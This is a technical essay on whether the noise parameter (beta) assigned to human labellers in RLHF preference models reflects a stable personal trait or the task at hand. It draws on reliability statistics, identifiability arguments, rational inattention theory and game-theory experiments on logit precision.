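# Is a human labeller's choice noise a stable trait or an artifact of the task?

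## What a labeller's noise parameter is, and what would make it a trait

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers pay labellers to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nobody does this with perfect consistency, so the methods include a model of human error, and some of them give each labeller a "rationality" number that measures how reliably they pick the better answer. Developers can then apply that number to the labeller's next batch of work. This is safe if the number reflects a stable trait of the labeller, but if it reflects the task or the day it was measured, developers end up trusting the wrong people.

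*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual training process into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model, already trained on a large body of text, on good answers that people wrote. Next, they collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to judge between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy.

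Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. A pairwise label records only that the second answer won. Researchers have to estimate how much better it was by statistical analysis of thousands of such labels.

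### The choice rule

Getting scores out of wins and losses takes an assumption about how choices depend on value. Most RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry rule, a logit model from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

The reward gap is A's score minus B's. The precision parameter β sets how strongly choices follow the gap. At β = 0, the labeller is equally likely to pick either answer, and as β grows, the labeller comes closer to always picking the higher-scoring one. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

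Take a reward gap of 1. A labeller with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time, one with β = 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with β = 2 reaches 88%. Wider and narrower gaps give this:

| | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 82% |
| β = 1 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| β = 2 | 62% | 88% | 99.8% |

Errors are common on close pairs and rare on clear ones, which is roughly how people behave. The 62% figure appears both for an erratic labeller on a clear pair and for a careful labeller on a close one, and we cannot distinguish the two from their choices alone.

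The rule is older than AI. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the usual derivation. The labeller assigns each answer a value, a random disturbance shifts each value a little, and the labeller picks the answer whose shifted value is highest. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the logit rule follows exactly, and β is one divided by the size of the disturbance. Dong and colleagues set that size to 1 for every labeller, for simplicity. This is normal practice, since plain Bradley–Terry amounts to β = 1 for all labellers.

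Game theorists call the same number precision and write it as λ. Researchers who study how people learn from rewards call it the inverse temperature, as Wilson and Collins (2019) do in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*.

A fitted β can reflect more than choice noise, which is the part of a person's choices that would change if they faced the same choice again under the same conditions. β drops whenever a labeller departs from the fitted scores, for whatever reason. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a famous puzzle in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be the more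 probable of the two. Many would presumably pick it again tomorrow. In a model with a single β, this steady bias looks like noise, and so do the choices of a labeller with consistent but unusual tastes.

A cruder model of error uses a lapse rate, the share of choices that people make at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early RLHF system whose designers assumed that people follow the logit rule 90% of the time and answer completely at random the other 10%. This lapse rate caps accuracy at 95% however obvious the better answer is, whereas under β alone the errors on obvious pairs almost disappear.

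### One number per person

The personal version of the rule replaces the common β with β_a, a separate value for each annotator a. Annotators share the same scores and differ only in how closely their choices follow them. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common way to handle differences among labellers, but they object that β_a stays "fixed across all contexts", though the same annotator may be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. They consider this problem plausible but do not measure it.

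The assumption is strongest where a method needs β_a before any labelling starts. For example, the algorithm in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses which "teacher" to ask about which pair of items, and it takes each teacher's rationality as already known. In practice, somebody would have to measure that rationality on earlier work and hope that it still applied.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates β from repeated comparisons. Every teacher judges the same pair of items many times, and each teacher's score is ln(1/P − 1), where P is the share of times they pick the worse item. A teacher who errs 27% of the time scores about 1, and one who errs 12% of the time scores about 2. These scores equal the teachers' β only if the reward gap between the items is 1. If the gap is 0.5, the true values are about 2 and 4. The ratio is the same in both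 cases, so the procedure recovers the relative size of the teachers' β.

Other researchers let the number go negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) builds on crowd-ranking models with a signed trust parameter for each annotator. Someone who systematically reports the worse item as better gets a negative value, and their labels are still useful.

Some researchers tie β to the feedback rather than the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) lets it depend on the kind of feedback, since someone may be clumsy at demonstrating a task but good at comparing two attempts at it. Horter and colleagues set a separate β for each comparison, with a lower value where a language model judges that a cognitive bias probably swayed the choice. Their formula does not include the annotator's identity. Researchers have therefore built both answers to the question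 into working methods, mostly without testing either on the same people over time.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose three labellers have β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 in a first session. A month later they label again. Leaving aside the case where everyone comes back with the same value, here are two ways it could go:

| | First session | Everyone doubles | People change places |
|---|---|---|---|
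| Ana | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.17 |

The strictest claim is that each person's β keeps its value, and both outcomes in the table refute it. Standard economic theory makes a similar assumption about preferences. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) finds that people's appetite for risk is only moderately stable, not stable enough for that theory, and recommends the looser definition psychologists use, under which a trait is stable if people keep their rank order even when the level changes. The doubling case meets this definition. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) points out that intelligence is the textbook example of such a trait. People keep their rank within their age group for decades, though a night without sleep lowers anyone's performance and reasoning declines in old age.

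The weakest claim is that the group average is stable. This holds in the last column, even though every labeller's rank has changed. A stable average doesn't show that individuals are stable, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stroop task is an example from psychology. People name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, note that a large replication project reproduced the effect in every attempt. Yet the size of one person's Stroop effect is often a poor guide to its size on a retest, as *Reliability and statistical power* explains. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* lists many later studies with the same problem, including some in computational modelling, the field that produces inverse temperatures. So even if study after study found that "labellers are about 73%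 accurate", a developer couldn't use that finding to decide which labellers to trust.

Reliability weighting means giving more weight to labels from annotators who seem less noisy. It needs the rank order and relative sizes of the annotators' βs to hold, but it does not need the first claim, because doubling everyone's β leaves the relative weights unchanged. Small errors in the relative sizes grow when they are turned into weights. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much information one comparison carries about the scores, and with a personal β put in, the information on close pairs rises with the square of β. One label from Cleo in the first session is then worth about four of Ben's and sixteen of Ana's. A developer who kept those weights after the three had changed places in the ranking would give the most weight to the wrong person.

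### Measuring agreement

Test-retest reliability is how well one measurement of a person agrees with a later one on the same task. Cross-task reliability is how well a measurement on one task agrees with a measurement of the same quantity on another. The usual statistic for both is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from lasting differences between people. Hedge and colleagues write it as

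ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance + between-session variance)

Between-session variance covers shifts that hit everybody, such as practice. Error variance covers the rest, where some people go up and others down.

Suppose lasting differences in β across a pool of labellers have a variance of 0.30, the error variance is 0.10, and the average does not shift. The ICC is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the company screens out its weaker applicants and the lasting variance shrinks to 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, even though the test is as precise as before. Hedge and colleagues stress that a measure can look unreliable simply because the people are alike. When labellers are alike, weighting them by β also gains little.

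Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give the reliability bands that many researchers quote. An ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent. They advise applying the bands to the whole confidence interval and warn that there is no standard threshold for acceptable reliability.

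They also recommend the "absolute agreement" form of the ICC for retests, which is lowered by a shift in everyone's level. That is too strict for weighting. In the doubling case, on a logarithmic scale where doubling is the same step for each person, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67, which is only moderate. The "consistency" form ignores a common shift and gives a perfect 1, which is the relevant figure for a developer who only wants to know how labellers compare.

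Accepted traits help set expectations for how stable and general a labeller's noise should be if it is a trait. Mata and colleagues put ten-year retest correlations at about .6 for the major personality traits and between .35 and .4 for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. A trait also doesn't have to explain all the variation across tasks. In intelligence research, one general factor explains about half of the variation in performance, and narrower abilities explain the rest.

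### What each answer predicts

If choice noise is a trait, labellers who are precise in March should be precise in June, and those who are precise at comparing summaries should also be precise at comparing code. Their ranking by β should stay similar across sessions and tasks, even if a hard task lowers everyone's β. If choice noise is an artifact of the task, both β and the ranking should change with the task. An intermediate possibility is that a labeller's β is stable on one kind of work but predicts little about their β on another. A developer could then weight labels within a job but should not reuse those weights on a different kind of work.

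Low agreement between tests is weaker evidence for the artifact view than it looks. If a labeller with β = 1 judges fifty pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, the expected score is 73%, but chance alone will spread results from about 61% to 85%, which correspond to β values of roughly 0.45 and 1.7. Ana, Ben and Cleo could therefore change rank between tests that short even if none of them had changed. High agreement can also wrongly support the trait view, because a labeller with steady but unusual tastes will get a low β in every session and on many tasks without being noisy. Detecting this requires showing the labeller the same pair twice to see whether the answer changes.

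## Theory: why one estimated number mixes the person with the task

β and the reward gap enter the logit rule only as a product, so collecting more labels doesn't help separate them. If β doubles and every gap halves, each choice keeps the same probability.

Suppose the labeller Ben has a β of 1 that never changes. On one job he compares summaries of very uneven quality, where the reward gap is 2, and he picks the better one 88% of the time. On another he compares polished answers with a gap of 0.5 and picks the better one 62% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know the gaps, and assumes a gap of 1 on both jobs, would estimate Ben's β as 2 from the first job and 0.5 from the second. Those are the true values for Cleo, the best of the three labellers, and Ana, the worst.

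The analyst can also make the opposite mistake. If Ben's β rose from 0.5 on the summaries to 2 on the polished answers, he would score 73% on both jobs, and the analyst would report that his noise was stable.

The same point holds outside the logit rule. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves it for a model with normally distributed noise, in which each answer has its own average reward and noise level. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive constant leaves every preference probability unchanged.

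Economists have found this problem in data from real people. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, reanalysed an experiment in which 53 people each made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to 150 pounds, and estimated a precision λ and a coefficient of risk aversion for each person. In the usual formula for the utility of money, a higher coefficient makes the differences in utility between the same prizes numerically smaller, so the model needs a larger λ to produce the same choices. In the estimates, the logarithm of λ rose almost linearly with risk aversion. The slope was 4.24, so two people whose coefficients differed by 0.5 differed about eightfold in λ. Much of that difference probably comes from the units of utility and has little to do with how erratically anyone chose. Stating the prizes in pounds did not fix the scale of λ, because the choice rule uses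 the money's utility to each person.

### Pinning down the scale

Many models fix the scale by convention. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward gap by a rationality function that depends on context, such as the labeller's age or background. They set part of that function in advance and estimate the rest. If they estimated all of it, they could double the rationality, halve the rewards and fit the data equally well.

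A convention such as setting the average β to 1 is harmless within one dataset but causes problems when someone compares two. If an analyst does this in both March's and June's data, the average will look stable whether or not it changed.

A calibration task supplies the missing reward differences. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a configurable interface for collecting human feedback, describes a method in which researchers ask for feedback on behaviour whose true reward they know, then fit β using the known differences. Suppose a robot earns one point for every parcel it delivers, and labellers pick the run with more points. If Ben is right 88% of the time when the runs differ by two points, his β is 1 per point. If he is right 62% of the time when they differ by half a point, his β is still 1 per point, and the false change from the earlier example disappears.

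The researchers now have Ben's β for parcels. When he goes on to judge essays, nobody knows the reward gaps, and using the parcel figure means assuming that β is the same for both tasks, which is the point in dispute. Calibrating on several tasks with known rewards would test that assumption, at least among tasks of that kind. Metz and colleagues doubt that a single calibration at the start is enough. They suggest several calibration phases, or regularly mixing items with known rewards into the ordinary work, along with repeats of earlier items to check consistency.

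*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gets the scale from a different kind of label, which records whether a single answer clears a fixed standard. Two such standards are enough. Suppose they are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale. If an answer clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its average reward must be 1 and its noise must have a standard deviation of 1. If it still clears the higher one 50% of the time but the lower one only 69%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. To compare labellers this way, a developer would need all of them to understand the standards in the same way, and to keep doing so across tasks.

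### What ratios between labellers can show

Reliability weighting needs only the relative sizes of the labellers' βs, and under certain conditions choices do reveal those.

A labeller who picks the better answer with probability P has log-odds of ln(P/(1 − P)), which equal β × reward gap. If Cleo and Ben judge the same pair and agree about what makes an answer good, the reward gap is the same for both. Dividing Cleo's log-odds by Ben's then cancels the unknown gap, as it did for the teachers who all judged the same pair of items, and leaves the ratio of Cleo's β to Ben's.

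This turns the trait hypothesis into something a developer can test. Write it as

β(person, task) = person factor × task factor

The task factor can be anything. Nobody can separate it from the size of the gaps, and for this purpose nobody has to. The hypothesis says only that the ratio between two people is the same on every task. Here are two ways a move from summaries to code could turn out:

| | Summaries | Code, if the hypothesis holds | Code, if it fails |
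|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: share correct | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| Cleo: share correct | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| Ben: log-odds | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cleo: log-odds | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo's β ÷ Ben's β | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone comparing raw accuracy would wrongly conclude that Cleo's advantage depends on the task. Cleo's lead shrinks from 15 points to 11 in the middle column, although neither labeller has changed. On very easy pairs, with a gap of 4, it would shrink to 2 points.

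The test requires the labellers to see the same items, or random draws from the same pool. If a manager routes the easy pairs to Cleo, so that her gaps are twice as wide as Ben's, her apparent advantage doubles from 2 to 4. Labellers who share no items can't be compared this way unless other people's work links them. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the parallel result for answers, that their Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. The test is also unreliable on very hard tasks. If both labellers score 52%, the ratio is one near-zero number divided by another, and sampling error swamps it.

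Metz and colleagues combine the influences differently. For simplicity, they propose to treat β as a weighted sum:

β = α_type × β_type + α_task × β_task + α_progress × β_progress + …

The terms stand for the type of feedback, the task, and how far the AI system's training has progressed. The α are weights, which could all be equal. The further terms bring in the labeller. They list personality, knowledge and mental effort among the influences on feedback quality, but they think studies can measure these only partly, because such influences are hard to separate from everything else.

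Adding the person and task parts of β has different consequences from multiplying them. Suppose β is the average of a person part, 1 for Ben and 2 for Cleo, and a task part, 2 for an easy task and 0 for a hopeless one. Ben's β is then 1.5 on the easy task and 0.5 on the hopeless one, while Cleo's is 2 and 1. The difference between them stays at 0.5, but the ratio of Cleo's β to Ben's rises from 1.33 to 2, so weights from one task would be wrong on the other. Averaging also gives Ben a β of 0.5 on a task where nobody can tell the answers apart, whereas multiplying gives everyone zero. A researcher can see the constant difference only after calibrating the reward scale on both tasks, because unknown reward gaps stretch or shrink it. The averaging formula is a proposal, and Metz and colleagues had not yet run the large user study that might support it.

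Some researchers make no assumption about how person and task combine. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI systems understand emotion, fits a separate reliability number to each annotator for each perspective and each emotional dimension, such as how pleasant or intense an emotion is. It describes the result as a "task-conditioned model estimate" of reliability, not an independent measure of accuracy. This approach is cautious, but each estimate rests on fewer labels. The method therefore starts from an expected reliability of about 83% and departs from it only as evidence accumulates. Annotators with few labels will therefore have similar estimates to one another and across dimensions, even if their true reliability differs.

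### Dissent that passes for noise

The ratio test assumes that labellers want the same things. Suppose Dana likes short answers and disagrees with the other labellers on 30% of items, always the same ones. Eli shares the majority's taste but makes random mistakes 30% of the time. Both match the majority on 70% of items, so with an assumed gap of 1, both get a β of 0.85.

Asking Dana and Eli to label the same items again separates the two. Dana repeats every answer, so her self-agreement, the share of items on which she gives the same label twice, is 100%. Eli gives the same label twice when he is right both times (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or wrong both times (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), for a total of 58%. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that interactive feedback has this advantage more generally, because a well-chosen question can separate preferences from noise.

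If labellers judge each item several times, a developer could also compare a labeller's log-odds across items. Random slips move the log-odds toward zero on every item, while dissent reverses their sign on particular items and does not change the others.

Most preference datasets contain one label per person per item, so a model fitted to them treats disagreement between people as noise. This is even part of the usual justification for the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), developers who apply the model to pooled labels assume that each annotator is drawn at random from a population and that the randomness in the label comes from that annotator's personal bias. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry rule results. Under these assumptions, every annotator could be perfectly consistent, and the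 β of the pooled data would measure how much tastes vary in the population, not anyone's choice noise.

Pooling people's choices can make disagreement between them indistinguishable from random choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ and the data consist only of pairwise choices, no finite dataset reveals the mix of preferences behind them. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Rankings of all three answers would distinguish the two cases, because the divided population would produce only two orders, while random rankers would produce all six.

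Methods that estimate reliability and the right answer together are vulnerable to this problem. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each pair of answers has one unobserved true preference. Its procedure alternates between estimating the true preferences from the labels and estimating each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit those preferences. Training then gives more weight to signals that look reliable. This should work well if Eli is the only problem. But the procedure doesn't check whether an annotator would give the same answers again, so Dana would also come out as unreliable. Her labels would then count for less in the next round, and the estimated truth would move further toward the majority.

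A similar difficulty came up with expert labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of mental health care questions annotated by clinicians, who often disagree on such questions. Its Bradley–Terry model gives each annotator an offset and a slope, and the slope works much like β. The researchers had to limit both, because otherwise the model could account for contradictory labels by pushing one annotator's parameter to an extreme. With these limits, the model always ranked the answer preferred by the question's author in the top three of five, while the model without annotator parameters ranked it last at least once. The annotator parameters therefore improved agreement with the question's author, but that author is only one more expert, and the paper calls this measure less than ideal.

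Self-agreement is a better guide to noise than agreement with others, but it is still affected by the scale problem. Ben, with his constant β of 1, would agree with himself 79% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2 and 53% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.5. A labeller who repeats every answer is certainly not noisy, but one who repeats only half may be careless or may have been given a batch of near-ties.

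### Lapses that pass for low precision

Lapses can distort β too. Wilcox adds a lapse rate ω, which he calls a "tremble" probability, to the logit rule. The chance of picking the better answer becomes

P = (1 − ω) × logit probability + ω/2

Suppose Cleo has a β of 2 and a lapse rate of 20%, and both are completely stable. An analyst who knows the gaps but leaves lapses out of the model would find this:

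| Reward gap | Share correct | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7 |

Cleo seems to get worse as the task gets easier, even though her precision and lapse rate are both stable. The logit rule predicts almost no mistakes on obvious pairs, so a few lapses there lower her estimated β sharply. Lapses also make the ratio test unreliable. If Ben never lapses, the ratio of Cleo's estimated β to his falls from 1.6 on the closest pairs to 0.7 on the widest, which reverses their order.

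Obvious pairs also make it possible to estimate the lapse rate separately from λ. In the lottery experiment, a few pairs contained one lottery that was plainly better, with higher chances of the larger prizes. Wilcox's model treats every mistake on those pairs as a tremble, so their error rate is ω/2, and the remaining pairs determine λ. A labelling company could do the same with pairs in which one answer is gibberish. A labeller with a lapse rate of 20% would get about one in ten of those pairs wrong.

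### Why precision might depend on the task

The task effects described so far distort the measurement of β even if β itself is constant. Several theories in economics give reasons to expect that precision also changes with the task.

One of them starts from the effort of finding out which option is better. In Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a person who doesn't yet know what the options are worth can study them before choosing, and pays for the information. The cost is proportional to how much uncertainty the studying removes, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. Someone who balances this cost against the benefit of choosing well ends up following a version of the logit rule:

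P(A over B) = w_A exp(v_A/k) / (w_A exp(v_A/k) + w_B exp(v_B/k))

Here v_A and v_B are the true values, k is the cost of a unit of information, and w_A and w_B are the probabilities of choosing each option before looking. (Matějka and McKay write k as λ, which game theorists use for precision, roughly the inverse of k.) If the options look alike beforehand, w_A and w_B are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit rule with β = 1/k.

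On this account, β measures how easily someone can find out which answer is better, which should depend on both the person and the material. Checking a one-line fact takes little effort, while checking a long proof takes a lot, though less for a mathematician.

The weights matter when the options don't look alike. Suppose a labeller knows which model wrote each answer, and the weights are 0.8 for the famous model's answer and 0.2 for the other. If the other answer is better by 1 and k is 1, the labeller still picks it only 40% of the time. A plain logit fit would give this labeller a negative β on such pairs, even though they are choosing as well as they can given the effort it takes to get information.

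The theory predicts that people attend more closely when more depends on the choice, because multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by it. If a company doubles the bonus for correct labels, the log-odds double, and an analyst who measures gaps in answer quality would estimate a β twice as large. The spread of values has no such effect as long as the options look alike beforehand, because choices on a given pair then depend on that pair's gap and not on the other pairs.

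Matějka and McKay contrast this with an older version of the theory in which people can process only a fixed amount of information. Higher stakes can't increase their attention, so doubling every payoff leaves their choices just as noisy. But if the values spread out while the gap between two options stays the same, people judge that pair less precisely, because the same attention has to cover bigger differences.

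*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) applies the theory to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks that also supplies many labellers. The data cover workers' decisions to take a job, not the labels they produce. Wang estimates the cost of information as a function of the job posting, and finds it close to zero when the description specifies both what to do and how much work there is. According to the model, halving this cost would raise the average chance that a worker takes a job from 2.6% to 8.9%, and lower the wage elasticity, which measures how strongly workers respond to pay, from 0.29 to 0.07. Using the response to pay to rank the two cases by precision would therefore put the higher-cost case first, although its choices are less precise. The study is good evidence that postings differ in how hard they are to judge, but it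 can't show whether workers differ, because the model gives all of them the same cost for a given posting.

A second theory lets people set their precision directly. It extends quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in which every player follows the logit rule and correctly anticipates how the others play. In Friedman (2020), in *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, each player first chooses a precision λ, taking the other players' behaviour as given, and then plays by the logit rule with that λ. The player's problem is to

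choose λ to maximise (expected payoff at precision λ) − C(λ)

where C(λ) is the cost of being precise. The ordinary model with a given λ comes back as a limiting case for suitable cost functions.

Applied to a single labeller with no opponents, the idea leads somewhere unexpected. Let the payoff from a correct choice exceed the payoff from a wrong one by the gap, and let precision cost a fixed amount per unit, 0.1 for one labeller and 0.2 for another. Their best choices are:

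| Gap | λ at a cost of 0.1 | λ at a cost of 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

When little is at stake, the labeller who needs more effort to be precise makes none and answers at random. As the stakes rise, λ goes up and then comes down, because at a gap of 4 even modest precision gets 99% of choices right and more would add little. The ratio between the two labellers' λ therefore keeps changing, and they would fail the ratio test even though the effort each needs to be precise is a perfectly stable trait.

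Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that precision depends on the game itself. Players start by choosing at random and become more precise with experience, as long as their responses to one another settle down. In some games, play starts to cycle once precision passes a certain level, so their experience stops being a good guide and precision stops rising. Compte therefore sees no reason to fit a common β across games and expects β to be high where the equilibrium is easy to learn. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number changes the estimated β but not the predicted choices. A labeller who judges pairs alone has no other players to react to, so this mechanism would matter for labelling only where pay depends on other labellers' answers.

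Wilcox proposes a third theory, contextual utility, which borrows from experiments on hearing. People confuse the same two tones more often when the experiment covers a wider range of tones. By analogy, a difference in value should be harder to notice when the values at hand are further apart. For a choice between lotteries S and T,

P(S over T) = logit of λ × (V(S) − V(T)) / (V(best prize) − V(worst prize))

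where the prizes are those in the pair. Assume for simplicity that a pound is always worth the same, and set λ to 10. One option is 50 pounds for certain and the other is a 60% chance of 100 pounds, which is worth 60 on average. The difference is 10, the range is 100, and people pick the gamble 73% of the time. Multiply every prize by ten and the ratio doesn't change, so neither do the choices. Now replace the gamble with a 30% chance of 200 pounds. It is still worth 60 on average, but the range has doubled, and people pick it only 62% of the time. In one well-known set of lottery choices, Wilcox found that this model explained the data as well as or better than rivals without the range, and was especially good at predicting new choices.

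The formula doesn't transfer directly to labelling. If each answer has one definite value, the range within a pair is the gap itself, so the ratio of gap to range is always 1 and accuracy would be the same on close pairs as on obvious ones. A version that takes the range over the whole batch, much as in the hearing experiments, suits labelling better. Under that version, a labeller who has just seen a run of brilliant and terrible answers would be worse at telling two decent ones apart.

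The theories give different answers to two simple experiments:

| | All payoffs double | Same gap, but the range of values doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant β | Log-odds double | No change |
| Rational inattention, constant unit cost | Log-odds double | No change |
| Rational inattention, fixed capacity | No change | Log-odds fall |
| Precision chosen at a cost | Log-odds rise, not in proportion | Log-odds may rise or fall |
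| Contextual utility | No change | Log-odds halve |

Constant β and rational inattention with a constant unit cost make the same predictions in both columns, so varying payoffs can't separate them. Varying how hard the material is to inspect could, because only rational inattention makes β depend on that difficulty. Games provide some evidence about the left-hand column. Friedman's *Stochasticity in Games* develops another model, which places the noise in players' beliefs about their opponents and predicts no change when all payoffs grow in proportion. This model fits the documented effects of payoff size better than the standard model does.

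A labeller's β can change with the task even if the labeller has a stable trait. Under contextual utility, β is a person factor, λ, times a task factor, one over the range of values. Everyone's β would fall by the same proportion on a batch with a wider range, so the ratios between labellers that reliability weighting depends on would stay the same. If labellers instead choose how precise to be by weighing precision against effort, those ratios change whenever the stakes do, and a developer would have to measure how much effort precision takes each labeller.

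## Experiments with games: how logit precision changes from game to game

Laboratory games have known reward gaps, which labelling data lack. Experimenters set the payoffs, usually in cash, and record how often each player's opponents choose each action, so they can calculate how much more one option was worth than another on average. If people were equally precise in every task, estimates of λ from different games should agree.

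The usual model for such data is quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*. Each player chooses by the logit rule and takes into account that the others choose noisily too. In one version of matching pennies, Row picks Up or Down while Column picks Left or Right. Row wins 3 points for Up and Left, and 1 point for Down and Right. In the other two cases Column wins 1 point. Both players in this example have a λ of 1.

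If Row expects Column to pick at random, Up is worth 1.5 points on average and Down 0.5. The gap is 1, so Row picks Up 73% of the time. If Column expects this, Right is worth 0.73 points on average and Left 0.27, so Column picks Left 39% of the time. That makes Up less attractive to Row, who now picks it 63% of the time. The adjustments get smaller until Row picks Up 66% of the time and Column picks Left 42% of the time. This is an equilibrium because each player's choices are a logit response to the other's actual choices.

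With λ at 5, the frequencies would be 60% and 27%. As λ grows without limit, they approach the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 25%, in which neither player could gain by choosing differently. In experiments, raising Row's own prize for Up makes Row pick it more often, as quantal response equilibrium predicts. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, because Row's frequencies have to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right and so depend only on Column's prizes.

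Researchers estimate λ by finding the value whose equilibrium frequencies make the observed choices most probable. They normally fit one value to the whole group of players.

### Estimates from one game to the next

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested whether a single λ could fit four games in *The effects of payoff magnitude and heterogeneity on behavior in 2 × 2 games with unique mixed strategy equilibria*. They ran eight sessions with 12 Caltech students each and 50 rounds per game. Every game had two players with two actions each and, as in the example above, unequal prizes. Separate fits gave a λ of 5.38 in game A, 0.75 in game B, 1.97 in game C and 7.33 in game D, and a statistical test rejected a common value. For the same payoff gap, a player who would make the better choice 59% of the time at game B's λ would make it 94% of the time at game A's.

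Games A and C are the most informative pair because C is A with every payoff multiplied by four. If λ were constant, the log-odds of a better choice would quadruple, so a player who faced the same opponent behaviour in both games and chose the better option 73% of the time in A would choose it 98% of the time in C. But λ in C was only 37% of its value in A, which implies a share of 81%. McKelvey and colleagues also fitted a model in which players differ in λ, and its central λ fell from 4.48 in A to 1.12 in C. That is a quarter of its value in A, which cancels the fourfold increase in payoffs and leaves the share at 73%. The players behaved as if they were responding to relative rather than absolute payoffs. Contextual utility predicts this, as does the version of rational inattention in which people have a fixed capacity for information.

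If labellers behave in the same way, a β from a calibration task will depend on how widely the rewards in that task were spread. Calibrating on items whose rewards lie four times as far apart would give a β a quarter as large. Reliability weights would still hold if everyone's β fell by the same proportion. McKelvey and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened with λ, because they fitted each game separately and didn't track any one student's λ from game to game. The spread of λ across players also changed between the two games, so a uniform rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

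*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) summarises other experiments, whose results are mixed. Most researchers estimate a new λ for each version of a game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a bonus. People name lower amounts when the bonus is larger, and Capra and colleagues accounted for this shift with a single fixed error distribution. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution in auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games. Like Cason and Reynolds, they suggested that the amount of noise needed to fit the data changes with the scale of the payoffs.

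According to Haile and colleagues, McKelvey and Palfrey found in their 1995 paper that the best-fitting error distribution also changed as players gained experience, and their later work with Fey found the same in another game. A β estimated from a labeller's first week could likewise be wrong for their tenth week.

The widest set of games comes from Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*. They had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 different games once each, with a new random partner every time. In 12 of the games the estimated λ lay between 0.05 and 0.18. These estimates agree fairly closely, given that each rests on about 74 choices. In the other five games, the estimates were 0.03, 0.42, 0.98 and, in two cases, infinite.

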